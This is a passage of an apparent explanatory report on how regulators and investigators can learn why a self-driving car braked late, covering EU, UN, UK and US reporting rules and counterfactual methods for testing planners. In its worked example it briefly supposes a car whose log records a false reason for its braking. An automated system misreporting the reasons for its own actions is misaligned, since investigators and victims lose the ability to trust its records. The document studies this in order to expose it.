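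The choice of trigger matters as much as the list of fields. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a trigger based on time to collision, the time left before impact if nobody changes speed. GlobalAutoRegs lists that proposal and a position paper on such a trigger from associations of carmakers and suppliers, dated a few days earlier. In the invented case the pedestrian appears 20 m ahead of a car doing 12 m/s, so the time to collision is about 1.7 s. A trigger set at 2 s would fire at once, before the car had started to brake, and would also fire in the near miss.

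Industry reasonably worries about triggers that fire too often. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), the same associations argue that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for data that a truck has to store for months. They favour recording when a collision is detected, possibly adding airbag-type triggers. This would save storage but leave most near misses unrecorded.

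*Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport consultancy TRL, suggests that investigators can work out a vehicle's interactions with other road users from its logged lighting, signalling and braking. Those records would show how the car responded, but not what it expected the other person to do. The elements mentioned in the drafting groups' published notes do not include forecasts or rejected plans either. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the groups have yet to finish their work on data storage and in-service reporting, so they could still add forecasts and rejected plans.

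China is writing its own national regulation. Its representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the regulation builds on the UN draft with additional and more detailed provisions.

### Great Britain has the powers but not the details

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets British authorities demand an explanation. A regulator can send an information notice to the company responsible for a self-driving vehicle or the company operating it, and can require individuals to attend an interview. A company that gives false safety information or withholds relevant information can face prosecution, with heavier penalties in cases involving a death or serious injury. The manufacturer of the second invented car might face such a charge if it passed on the car's false log entry as the reason for the crash.

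The Act also provides for inspectors to investigate incidents. Like Britain's air and rail accident investigators, they look for causes to reduce future risk and do not decide blame or liability. They will have powers to enter premises and obtain evidence. An inspector could ask directly for the forecast of the rear-end collision and for the engineers' reasons for letting that forecast delay braking, but only if the car or the company had kept that information.

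Most of this is not yet operating, because almost all of the Act's provisions depend on secondary legislation (Wright, Argo and Machin, *UK government’s call for evidence on automated vehicle regulation*, 2026). The framework will have three parts: technical approval of the vehicle, authorisation for it to drive itself, and regulation while it is in use (Lewis Silkin, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). Ministers have not yet decided which data a vehicle must record, for how long, or how soon the company must report an incident.

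The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) asked for evidence between 4 December 2025 and 5 March 2026 on topics including data collection and incident investigation. The government had not published a formal response when the law firm Simmons & Simmons reviewed progress in summer 2026 in *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*.

In a separate consultation that has moved faster, the UK government published draft safety principles on 17 June 2026. It intends to lay the final version before Parliament in 2027, according to its *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* says regulators will use the principles when they authorise vehicles, monitor them and assess their performance each year, and gives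 the second half of 2027 as the target for the secondary legislation. Until then, someone drafting an explanation for a British regulator won't know what it must contain, although they know who may demand it.

### The United States: certify first, explain later

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors. They can then sell the vehicles without prior approval from the regulator, NHTSA, which checks compliance afterwards.

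Tesla put its two-seat Cybercab into commercial service on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an inquiry a day later (Condon, 2026, *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch*). The car has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, but according to WardsAuto, Tesla had told the agency that it complied with every federal standard. NHTSA is examining the technical data and processes behind that declaration, including whether Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards do not apply to its automated vehicles.

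The inquiry requires Tesla to justify its certification, but not to explain why a Cybercab yielded to one pedestrian and not another. A car could pass every equipment standard with the 0.8 s rule in its planner. European manufacturers have to argue that their driving software is safe before they sell the car. In the United States, federal scrutiny of how the software treats other road users usually starts after something has gone wrong.

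NHTSA gets most of its information about crashes through its Standing General Order, which it first issued in 2021 and amended for the third time in 2025. A company must report certain crashes if the driving system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The 2025 amendment extended the reporting deadline from one day to five calendar days after the company learns of the crash, and removed a separate ten-day report (Mayer Brown, 2025). The five-day deadline covers the more serious crashes, including those in which a car hits a pedestrian. Companies report other crashes involving fully automated systems monthly.

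On the form, the company gives details such as the location, weather, speed, and how the car and the other party were moving before the crash, followed by a narrative. In a 2026 notice, NHTSA describes the contents as "basic information sufficient for NHTSA to identify those crashes warranting follow-up". The report need not explain why the car responded as it did. For the invented crash, a company could truthfully write that a pedestrian emerged from behind a van and that the car braked before impact. It would not have to mention the forecast that delayed the braking. A near miss needs no federal report, because the order covers only crashes.

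NHTSA asks about causes when it follows up. It can open a defect investigation and demand documents, data and written answers. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), for example, went to Tesla as part of an inquiry into manoeuvres by its Full Self-Driving software that may have broken traffic laws. Such requests commonly ask for the manufacturer's own assessment of the alleged defect, including contributing causes and how the failure happened. An investigator can also ask for the car's forecasts and rejected plans, but the car may have overwritten them by then.

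The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is independent of NHTSA and investigates selected crashes. By law, it must establish the facts and probable cause of each crash it investigates, and it can subpoena evidence. It publishes findings and recommendations but cannot order a recall or fine a manufacturer. Federal law bars parties from using its reports as evidence in a civil claim for damages, although the facts its investigators gather may still reach the court. The bar on using reports makes it easier for a company to help find the cause without making the claimant's case for them, but it also means that a victim cannot rely on the NTSB's conclusion to prove a claim.

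### California

California also requires its own permits and reports. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled among the data the department will collect. Hard-braking data is a useful addition because it can reveal near misses. It might show a pattern of late braking, like the one in the invented case, before anybody was hurt.

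The rules also replace California's disengagement reports, in which companies listed every time a test driver or the system switched off automated driving. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* argues that those reports gave no meaningful insight into safety, partly because they included precautionary and routine interventions. Companies must now report a test driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that stopped the system from driving reliably.

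That criticism of disengagement counts is fair, since companies and journalists often used them to rank companies. But the old reports also had to describe, in plain language, what led to each disengagement. Suppose a test driver takes over because the car has wrongly predicted that a cyclist will stop. If every component was working as designed, the company may decide that no "system failure" occurred and report nothing. Prediction errors are particularly easy to leave unreported in this way.

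Since 1 July 2026, police officers who see an apparent traffic violation have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, and the DMV can demand further information about risky behaviour. Few other legal rules require a prompt answer about a single manoeuvre that hurt nobody.

An older California statute is stricter than EU law about raw data. A car approved for public use must keep the sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, in a form that nobody can alter, and the manufacturer must preserve it for three years. In the invented crash, that data would cover the moment the pedestrian appeared and, if the car also had rear-facing sensors, the car behind.

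### What the different rules require

| Rules | Position in December 2026 | What prompts a record or report | Deadline | What the manufacturer supplies | Forecasts or rejected plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force for limited uses | 17 logged occurrences; collisions and other safety problems | Without delay, one month or yearly | Data, with brief reasons "as appropriate" | No field |
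| UN Regulation 185 | Objection period still running | Triggering events; critical and significant occurrences | Depends on the final reporting rules | Data, images and a safety case | None in the published drafting notes |
| Britain's 2024 Act | Mostly awaiting secondary legislation | Regulator's notice or inspector's investigation | Not yet fixed | Answers, documents and evidence, which can include a causal account | An investigator could ask |
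| NHTSA's general order | In force | Crash with the system engaged in the previous 30 s | Five days or monthly | Basic data and a narrative | No field |
| NHTSA and NTSB investigations | In force | Decision to investigate | Set case by case | Data, documents and, on request, a causal account | An investigator could ask |
| California | New rules adopted April 2026 | Collisions, system failures, hard braking, police notices | 72 hours for police notices; others vary | Data and responses to notices | None among the listed metrics |

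The last column is the main problem in explaining how a car responded to other people. If the log omits the forecast and the rejected swerve, investigators may be unable to tell why the car waited to brake or whether the car in the next lane affected that decision.

An engineer could regenerate the forecasts by rerunning the recorded sensor data through the same software. EU law requires the log to identify the software version, but the recording rules do not require the manufacturer to keep a working copy for investigators. EU law does require that random elements in the simulation tools used for approval can be replayed exactly. Extending that requirement to crash investigations would be a modest step. The rerun would still need the manufacturer's cooperation, and it might not reproduce what the car did if timing differences in the real car affected its behaviour.

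A legal duty to record forecasts might force manufacturers to build their software in a particular way, because some end-to-end systems produce no explicit forecast to store. A more flexible rule could require manufacturers to save either the forecast and the leading alternatives, or enough data and software to reproduce them. Manufacturers could then choose their own design, and investigators would still have something to test.

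### What a crash victim can demand

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are made solely by automated means and have a legal or similarly significant effect on them. People injured by a self-driving car might expect this to entitle them to an explanation.

The right probably does not cover a car's decision not to brake, even though that decision is automated and being hit is a significant effect. The regulation's examples are refusals of online credit applications and automated recruitment, where an organisation decides something about an identified person. A planner that treats someone as a moving object 20 m ahead may not be making a decision about them in that sense. A victim has a better chance with the ordinary right to a copy of their personal data, which might produce video of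 the crash but not an explanation of why the car did not brake.

Where the right to an explanation applies, a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. The EU's Court of Justice ruled this in February 2025, in a case about a woman refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It said that handing over a complicated formula would not be enough. The court also held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then balances the two sides' interests.

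The EU's AI Act offers crash victims even less, because its right to an explanation covers decisions that organisations make using certain high-risk systems, such as those for employment or access to public benefits. Cars fall under a different part of the Act, which leaves most requirements to vehicle legislation. That legislation currently requires reports to authorities but gives injured people no equivalent right.

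Product liability law is more promising. Under a new EU directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and the court can require the manufacturer to present it in an understandable form. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so it does not cover cars already on the road.

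In Britain, people injured by a self-driving car may not need an explanation of its behaviour to be compensated. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer compensates people injured in an accident that the car caused while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The insurer and the manufacturer, which can both afford experts, then argue about the car's forecasts and braking delays. This helps victims financially, but those who want to know why they were hit may never find out.

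### Trade secrets and privacy

Manufacturers object most strongly to publication. Waymo sued the California DMV in 2022 to keep parts of its permit correspondence out of a public records release, including how its cars handle certain conditions and how it analyses collisions. It argued that disclosure could let rivals benefit from its investment and would make companies less open with regulators. A judge granted a preliminary injunction. In 2025 Tesla opposed the *Washington Post*'s attempt to get unredacted crash data from NHTSA, arguing that competitors could use the data to judge how well each version of its software worked.

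These concerns have some basis. Thousands of forecasts matched with thousands of scenes might help a competitor copy the model that produced them, though one planner decision reveals little. Engineers may also write less frankly about a failure if they expect newspapers to quote them.

Redaction can also remove the only part of a report that describes the event. NHTSA has let companies claim confidentiality for the narrative, the software version, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. In 2025 the narratives were blacked out in the public versions of Tesla's robotaxi reports but visible in Waymo's. In some reports, the field for the type of automation reads "Unknown, see Narrative", so readers can't learn the type if the narrative is redacted. NHTSA leaves those reports out of its charts. In June 2026 Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote to NHTSA about what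 the senator called dangerous gaps in its data collection, citing a Reuters investigation into Tesla's safety statistics.

The best reply to the manufacturers is that they can share confidential information with investigators without making it public. The NTSB can receive trade secrets under legal limits on their release, and American civil courts routinely let the other side's experts examine confidential material under protective orders. Waymo's readable narratives also suggest that a company can describe a crash without giving away its software. None of this justifies publishing source code, but it makes it hard to defend withholding a single forecast from the people investigating a collision.

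Privacy requires a different compromise, because the recordings include bystanders who never agreed to travel in the car. Location histories can reveal where a passenger lives, and 14 seconds of images from several cameras may show dozens of faces. The EU removes the date and vehicle identity from crash-recorder downloads. This kind of removal protects people in research data but makes it harder for an investigator to match a file to a particular crash. A forecast is much less intrusive than video. In the invented case, it could consist of a few predicted positions for "vehicle behind" and an estimated chance of collision, with no face or number plate, and the investigator would learn more about the late braking from it than from the images.

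## Testing which road user changed the car's decision

An investigator who has the recorded inputs and a working copy of the driving software can check a logged reason by deleting one road user from the scene, running the planner again and measuring how much the plan changes. This *removal test* is the kind of intervention a structural causal model describes, but it uses the real planner instead of the model's equations.

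### From the log to a changed plan

The investigator first reconstructs the road layout, the self-driving car's speed and route, and the position of every road user at each moment. The car's own recordings are the best source, but outsiders often have only video or written records. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, estimated speeds from surveillance and dashboard video by dividing the distance between two reference points by the time a car took to cover it. If a car covers 12 m at 12 m/s in video shot at 25 frames per second, miscounting by one frame changes the estimate by about 0.5 m/s.

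*CrashAgent* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) works from written crash reports and sketches instead. A search algorithm fills in the missing numbers by bringing the colliding vehicles close together and keeping everyone else apart. The resulting scenes are useful for testing new software, but they are weak evidence about the original crash because the algorithm picks speeds that produce a collision.

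Next, the investigator runs the software on the rebuilt scene without changing anything. If the rerun does not reproduce the decision the car made on the road, the reconstruction is missing something and the later steps will not explain the real crash. One likely gap is the planner's memory. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cleared this memory before every frame to keep its tests independent. That suits a survey of many scenes, but a planner that has tracked a tailgater for ten seconds may respond differently from one that has just detected it, so a crash investigator should also replay the seconds before the decision.

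The investigator then changes one thing, most simply by deleting a road user from the object list that perception passes to the planner. Some end-to-end systems have no such list, so researchers blank out the network's internal signal for that road user, as Guo and colleagues did, or edit the road user out of the camera images. *What Do They See?* (2026) describes using edited images to test a driving model that combines vision and language, and *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) extends the idea to models that write out their reasons.

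Finally, the investigator reruns the software and compares the new plan with the plan from the unchanged rerun. If the investigator used the original log instead, any difference between the test bench and the real car would look like an effect of removing the road user. The difference between plans is commonly measured as the average distance between matching points on the two paths or as the distance between their end points. A brief detour early in the plan may have a large effect on the average distance but almost none on the distance between end points.

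Many newer planners draw a plan at random from a range of possibilities, so two runs on identical inputs can produce different plans. *What Do They See?* compares the mean of many plans before and after a road user is removed. Comparing only the most similar plans from the two batches would hide real effects, because a new plan may resemble an old one by chance. The investigator has to measure how much the planner's output varies when the scene is unchanged, and count only changes larger than that.

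### The invented crash, one road user at a time

In the invented crash, the self-driving car is travelling at 12 m/s and needs 10.3 m to stop. Removing one road user at a time gives the following results, provided the pedestrian walks the same way each time.

| Removed | Pedestrian visible from | Ego vehicle's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 m | Brakes after 1.3 s | Hits the pedestrian at 9.1 m/s |
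| Car behind | 20 m | Brakes after 0.5 s | Stops 3.7 m short |
| Parked van | 32 m | Brakes after 1.3 s | Stops 6.1 m short |
| Car alongside | 20 m | Swerves | Passes clear |
| Pedestrian | – | Keeps going | No conflict |

Without the van, the car behind still delays the braking to 1.3 s, which uses up 15.6 m, but the ego vehicle has 32 m, which leaves a margin of 32 − 15.6 − 10.3 = 6.1 m. Removing the van leaves more room than removing the car behind, but the larger margin does not make the van a bigger cause.

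The result of deleting the van also depends on where the investigator deletes it. The van affects the ego vehicle by hiding the pedestrian from the sensors. If the investigator deletes the van only from the object list, the recorded sensor data still contains it, so the ego vehicle detects the pedestrian no sooner, the plan stays the same, and the van looks irrelevant. To get the 6.1 m result, the investigator has to remove the van from a simulated street and generate new sensor data.

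Testing only one moment can also mislead. At 0.5 s after the pedestrian appears, the planner holds its speed if there is a car behind and brakes if there isn't. At 1.3 s it brakes hard either way, so a test of that moment alone would not detect the earlier influence of the car behind. It is safest to repeat the test for every moment between the pedestrian's appearance and the impact.

A removal test also shows that the log entry is false for the invented car with the slow detector, because that car still brakes at 1.3 s when the car behind it is deleted.

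### When other drivers would have reacted

Log replay is the easiest way to find out what would have happened if the ego vehicle had braked at 0.5 s with the other car still close behind. In log replay, the ego vehicle moves differently while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. The recorded drivers cannot react to the change, so replay is accurate only while the ego vehicle also moves as it did in the recording.

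For example, suppose the car behind was 10 m back, with the same speed and brakes as the ego vehicle, and its driver began braking 2.0 s after the pedestrian appeared, 0.7 s after the ego vehicle did. If the ego vehicle instead brakes at 0.5 s, the replayed driver still waits until 2.0 s and travels 18 m in those 1.5 s. That is more than the 10 m gap, so the replay ends in a rear-end collision and seems to confirm the planner's forecast. The forecast was wrong, because a driver who responded to the brake lights in the same 0.7 s would travel only 8.4 m before braking and stop with 1.6 m to spare.

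*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in 2,636 scenes from a large collection of recorded drives. It gave the ego vehicle a different but feasible path and replayed everyone else's recorded movements. In 83.46% of the scenes, the ego vehicle collided with at least one other vehicle. The study selected scenes that would force somebody to react, so this isn't the failure rate of replay in general, but a disputed crash is likely to be that sort of scene.

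The alternative is reactive simulation, in which a model of driver behaviour moves the other road users in response to the ego vehicle. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) warns that such models are hard to keep stable over long runs and plausible in unfamiliar situations. Still, Zhang and colleagues found that learned models reduced collisions in which the other vehicle was at fault from 0.98 per scene with replay to about 0.14 with the best models and 0.62 with the worst.

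A simulator can produce realistic traffic and still react poorly to a vehicle it doesn't control. When a model called SMART controlled every vehicle, including the ego vehicle, there were 0.0125 such collisions per scene. When something else controlled the ego vehicle, there were 0.1419, more than eleven times as many. A simulator that controls both vehicles in an encounter can coordinate their movements, which nobody can do on a real street. SMART's vehicles also broke the benchmark's limits on feasible acceleration at a rate of nearly 10%, so some of the maneuvers that avoided collisions may have been physically impossible.

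These scores count collisions as failures of the simulator. *ReactDrive* (2026), a model that generates video of a scene in which road users respond to the ego vehicle's changed path, also treats a lower collision rate as better. But real drivers sometimes fail to stop, and an investigator may need to know how likely that was. If every simulated driver is alert and competent, early braking will nearly always look safe. In the example above, the car behind stops in time if its driver reacts within 0.83 s, and hits the ego vehicle otherwise. It would be more honest to give the result for a range of reaction times than to rely on the one the simulator learned.

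Replay can be reasonable in some tests. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses reactive traffic for training but replay for testing, because otherwise the score would mix the ego vehicle's performance with the accuracy of the model that drives the other traffic. Replay is also more defensible for vehicles in front of the ego vehicle, which have less reason to respond to it, but would be a poor way to study a vehicle following closely behind. Zhou used a predetermined path for the front car in simulated rear-end crashes, with Baidu's Apollo software driving the rear car.

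Whether explaining a decision requires simulating other road users' reactions depends on whether the question concerns only the decision or also what happens afterward. Engineers can test whether the car behind delayed the braking by comparing two plans made at the same moment, without simulating any reactions. To determine whether prompt braking would have left everyone unhurt, they need a model of how the driver behind would react.

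### Why attention weights are a poor shortcut

A removal test needs a new run for every road user, so engineers have looked for a method that needs less computation. Many planners are Transformers, the type of neural network that underlies most language models. A Transformer computes *attention weights*, which set how strongly information from each input mixes into each output. Engineers can read these weights without extra runs, but the road user with the most attention is not necessarily the reason for the manoeuvre.

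In November 2026, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, checked this reading against removal tests in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. They used PlanT 2.0, an open-source planner that takes a list of objects as input and produces a speed and a path. They deleted each object in turn and calculated its relevance:

R = max(Δv / 2.0 m/s, ADE / 1.5 m)

Here Δv is the change in planned speed, and ADE is the average displacement between the two planned paths. An object counts as relevant if R is greater than 1. Because R is the larger of the two terms, an object can qualify by making the car either slow down or steer elsewhere.

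The figures of 2.0 m/s and 1.5 m are noise floors. PlanT's output changes slightly when its input lists the same objects in a different order, though the order should make no difference. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured those changes and set each floor at the 99th percentile, so only about one in a hundred reorderings would change the output by more.

The formula can be tried on the invented crash, although a different planner would need its own noise floors. At 0.5 s, the planned speed for half a second later is 12 m/s with a car behind and 8.5 m/s without one. Both paths are straight, so R is the larger of 3.5 / 2.0 and 0, which is 1.75, and the car behind is relevant. If removing the car alongside moved the planned path sideways by an average of 2 m, that car's score would be at least 2 / 1.5, or 1.33.

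Lusvarghi and Gozalvez then tried three ways of combining attention weights into one score per object. One used only the weights from the network's last layer, one added up the weights from all layers, and one, called rollout, multiplied the weights through the layers to follow how information spreads. They ranked the objects by score and flagged those above the first sharp drop in the scores. None of the three methods found every relevant object, and the last-layer method was the least accurate throughout.

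| Road | Relevant objects found, scenes with one | Relevant objects found, scenes with two | Share of flags that were right, when attention flagged one object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, single lane | 98.3% | No such scenes | 27.9% |
| Straight, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Intersection, single lane | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Intersection, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

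Even these figures overstate how well attention performs, because the researchers used a sensitive threshold to measure the share of objects found and a strict one to measure the share of correct flags. A real system would have to use one threshold for both.

In these misses, attention tended to pick out the car ahead and overlook other vehicles that mattered. In one scene, two slow cars blocked both lanes and forced the ego vehicle to slow down, but attention picked out only the car in its own lane. At an intersection, it picked out a car directly ahead that was already leaving and missed the one crossing the ego vehicle's path. PlanT learned by imitating a rule-based driver that sets its speed mainly by the vehicle in front, which may be why its attention goes there whether or not that vehicle matters. An explanation based on these attention weights would often name the car ahead, and it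 would sound sensible even when other vehicles affected the decision.

The study is strong evidence against using attention to explain PlanT's decisions, but the removal test it uses as a reference also has flaws. The floor of 2.0 m/s is high. In the invented crash, an ego vehicle doing 10 m/s instead of 12 would hit the pedestrian at 1.4 m/s instead of 9.1, so an influence that the formula counts as noise could almost prevent the collision. Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026) point out in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* that removing objects one at a time also misses some pairs. If either of two oncoming cars is enough to make the ego vehicle wait, removing just one changes nothing. Some of the objects counted as attention's false alarms may therefore have mattered.

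An investigator explaining a single crash can shuffle the inputs for that scene a few hundred times and measure how much the car's plan changes. This gives a noise floor for that scene, which is better than a general one.

### A real influence can be a bad reason

A large removal effect shows that a road user changed the plan, but not that the planner was right to respond. Guo and colleagues looked for influences that make no physical sense. They ran SparseDrive, a published end-to-end planner, on 81 frames of real driving data and blanked out the detected road users one by one, 4,016 in all. They also scored each road user on whether it could physically affect the ego vehicle, based on its type, whether it was in or heading for the vehicle's path, how soon the two might collide, and the detector's confidence.

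On average, removing a relevant road user, meaning one that could affect the ego vehicle, changed the plan 9.5 times as much as removing an irrelevant one. But in a typical frame, the most influential irrelevant road user changed the plan as much as an average relevant one. This is a slightly unfair comparison of the largest of dozens of small effects with an average. Still, an explanation of a manoeuvre concerns a single moment, and at some moments SparseDrive responded to a road user that should not have mattered.

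In a separate artificial test, the researchers wrote a simple planner that brakes for roadside mailboxes. Deleting a mailbox changed its plan more, on average, than deleting a vehicle in its path. So "The car braked because of the mailbox" is a true explanation, and an engineer who received it would learn of a defect in the planner.

However, it is risky to use geometry to judge which road users should matter. The score is close to zero for anything behind the ego vehicle or off to the side, and the vehicle's corridor extends only 2 m either side of its centre. In the invented crash, the car behind and the car alongside would both count as physically irrelevant, although the first explains the late braking and the second explains the failure to swerve. Guo and colleagues also propose deleting flagged road users while the car is driving, to stop them distorting the plan. If that filter deleted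 the car alongside, the ego vehicle could swerve into it.

Human judgement has the opposite weakness, because people can label a road user as important when it didn't affect the car's plan. Lusvarghi and colleagues tested a scenario in which another car stops before a junction and gives way to the self-driving car. The driving software planned the same trajectory with and without the other car, but human annotators had labelled a similar car as important in an earlier dataset. They were marking what looked dangerous to them, which is sensible but doesn't show what affected the planner's decision.

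### Undoing one action instead of deleting a driver

Deleting a driver is a drastic change. Most disputes are about something a driver did, such as pulling out or following too closely, and the twin-world method of Howard and colleagues undoes only that action. In the copied world, the other driver stays on the road and keeps doing what they were doing before it.

In the invented crash, this would mean undoing the acceleration that brought the car behind so close. That car might then be 24 m back, or two seconds at 12 m/s. If the ego vehicle now brakes at 0.5 s, the short gap caused the delay, not just the presence of a car behind. Removing that car altogether can't reveal this distinction, which matters to a court.

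Howard and colleagues study human drivers filmed from above, so they have no planner to rerun and must build a substitute for one. They list the actions a driver could have taken at the moment of decision and simulate the outcome of each. They describe each outcome by five measures: changing lane, keeping a two-second gap, ending up faster, ending up slower, and avoiding a collision. They then give each outcome a target value of e^(−d), where d is its distance from what the driver did, so the actual choice scores close to 1 and very different ones score close to 0.

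Linear regression then finds the weights on the five measures that best reproduce those values. These weights are the driver's *reward profile*, an estimate of what the driver cared about at that instant. The method learns a new profile for each decision, so it can represent a momentary lapse as well as a settled habit. The stand-in planner uses the same profile in both worlds.

Howard and colleagues tested the method on 115 scenes from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Each scene had two cars close together in one lane, plus unrelated cars, and the correct answer was a causal link between the two close cars and no other links. The method found about 84% of the true links (a recall of 0.835). Its F1 score, which balances missed links against false ones, was 0.768. Together, those figures imply that about 71% of the links it reported were true.

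The new method was tested against three versions of the researchers' earlier method and three statistical techniques that look for causal patterns in time series: Granger causality, TiMINo and DYNOTEARS. Only one of the earlier versions had a higher F1 score than the new method. That version did not model what drivers value, so it could detect that one car affected another but explained less about why. The new method reported far fewer false links than the earlier version that did model what drivers value, using rewards.

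These scores have two limitations. The answers counted as correct assume that two cars close together in a lane influence each other, which is usually true, but nobody checked it scene by scene. The test also counted any link between the right pair of cars as correct, whatever the reason. In one scene from another dataset, the method correctly linked two vehicles, but its stand-in planner steered one of them off the road in both worlds. The reward measures did not cover staying on the road. An explanation based on that run would name the right driver but otherwise make no sense.

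The choice of threshold strongly affects which differences the test detects. The method scores the difference between two actions as 0.1 times a combination of differences in target speed, target lane and timing. If two plans reach the same speed 0.8 s apart, the score is 0.08. The researchers tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and even 0.1 would miss a delay like the one in the invented crash. A change of lane alone scores 0.32, so a threshold of 0.4 would miss that as well. The researchers recommend a threshold of zero, which counts any difference.

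### Sampling alternative histories

A removal test compares the real scene with only one alternative. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, a method for explaining driving decisions that uses a hundred alternatives. CEMA rolls the scene back to a point before the decision and repeatedly simulates it forward, with the other drivers choosing different destinations and manoeuvres. For each run, it records whether the ego vehicle still took the action being explained.

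CEMA then fits a logistic regression to predict the ego vehicle's action from features of the other road users' behaviour, such as "vehicle 1 decelerates". The weight on each feature is its *effect size*. To explain the purpose of the action, CEMA compares average outcomes, such as journey time or collisions, between runs with and without the action.

Suppose a simulator replays the invented crash 100 times, and the car behind follows closely in 60 of the replays. The ego vehicle brakes late in 54 of those 60 (90%) but in only 4 of the other 40 (10%), so close following gets a large weight. Because the simulator sets how the other road users drive, this pattern is less likely to come from a hidden common cause than a similar pattern in fleet logs. But it is still an average over many replays, so it does not establish what would have happened in this one crash.

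CEMA gives no effect size to a cause that never varies between runs. The parked van stays in place in all hundred histories, so CEMA's explanation would omit it, even though removing the van would have prevented the crash. Behaviour with a very low probability in the simulator poses a similar problem, so CEMA adds a little probability to every option. If the model gives the first of a driver's three possible destinations a probability of 100%, this adjustment lowers that to about 85% and gives each of the others about 8%. This makes more comparisons possible, but it also includes histories to which the planner had assigned almost no probability.

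In four simulated scenarios, CEMA identified the same causes as explanations written by the planner's designers. It still did so when the researchers added traffic until one scene held 20 vehicles and 180 features, most of them irrelevant. The designers of an interpretable planner are good judges of why it acts, but four scenarios is a small test.

*A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues, 2022) describes XAVI, an earlier system from the same group. XAVI reused records of the planner's search rather than running new simulations. In that search, the planner tries out sequences of manoeuvres against sampled movements of the other vehicles. XAVI turned the records into a network of probabilities and checked how the ego vehicle's choices shifted when another vehicle took a particular route. If the planner had predicted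 only one route for that vehicle, the measure was zero, however important the vehicle was, because there was no other route to compare. The researchers noted that removing each vehicle and planning again would be more robust, but might take a lot of computation.

The group also tested CEMA's explanations on people. On a five-point scale, 200 participants rated CEMA's explanations and the best of those written by 54 other people. The human explanations scored 0.16 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers did not mark which explanations came from CEMA, the gap was 0.22 points and statistically significant. Trust in self-driving cars was 0.11 points higher among people who had already seen explanations, but it was still low.

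These ratings, too, measure only how good an explanation sounds. The participants' written comments may be more useful to a manufacturer. CEMA's explanations often gave saving time as the reason for a manoeuvre, and some participants understood this reason but disliked it. Several said they would prefer the car to drive more cautiously, even if that took longer.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in how much access they need to the car's software.

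| Method | What the tester changes | What the tester needs | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting an object (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez) | One entry in the object list | A planner that runs, and its noise level | Misses objects that matter by blocking the view |
| Blanking a signal (Guo and colleagues) | One internal signal | Access to the inside of the network | Gives the network an input unlike its training data |
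| Twin worlds (Howard and colleagues) | One action by another driver | Recorded movements and a model of vehicle motion | Wrong or incomplete list of what drivers value |
| XAVI (Gyevnar and colleagues, 2022) | Nothing | Full records of the planner's search | Blind to vehicles with one predicted route |
| CEMA (Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) | Everyone's behaviour, many times | A simulator of the ego vehicle and the others | Ignores causes that never vary |
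| Attention weights | Nothing | The network's weights for that scene | Names what the network attends to, not what changed the plan |

Any method that deletes road users can create an unrealistic scene. If an investigator removes a pedestrian from a crossing but leaves three cars waiting there, the cars have no reason to be stopped. The planner may slow down because of them, and the pedestrian will seem to have had little influence. Undoing an action and simulating the consequences avoids some of these unrealistic scenes, but relies more on the simulator.

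Thresholds can also cause a different kind of error, because whoever runs the test can choose one after seeing the results. A manufacturer that wants to play down the 0.8 s rule could pick a threshold just high enough to hide it. Fixing the threshold before the test would prevent this. Publishing the raw change in speed and path with the verdict would also prevent it, because readers could then apply a different threshold.

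Direct removal is the best evidence for anyone who can run the actual planner, because it doesn't require a theory of what the planner optimizes. An outsider with only video has to use something like the twin-world method and defend the stand-in planner as well as the result. If a manufacturer offers an explanation from a simulated stand-in when it could have rerun its own software, the investigator should ask for the rerun.

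## Separating sufficient causes, necessary causes and responsibility

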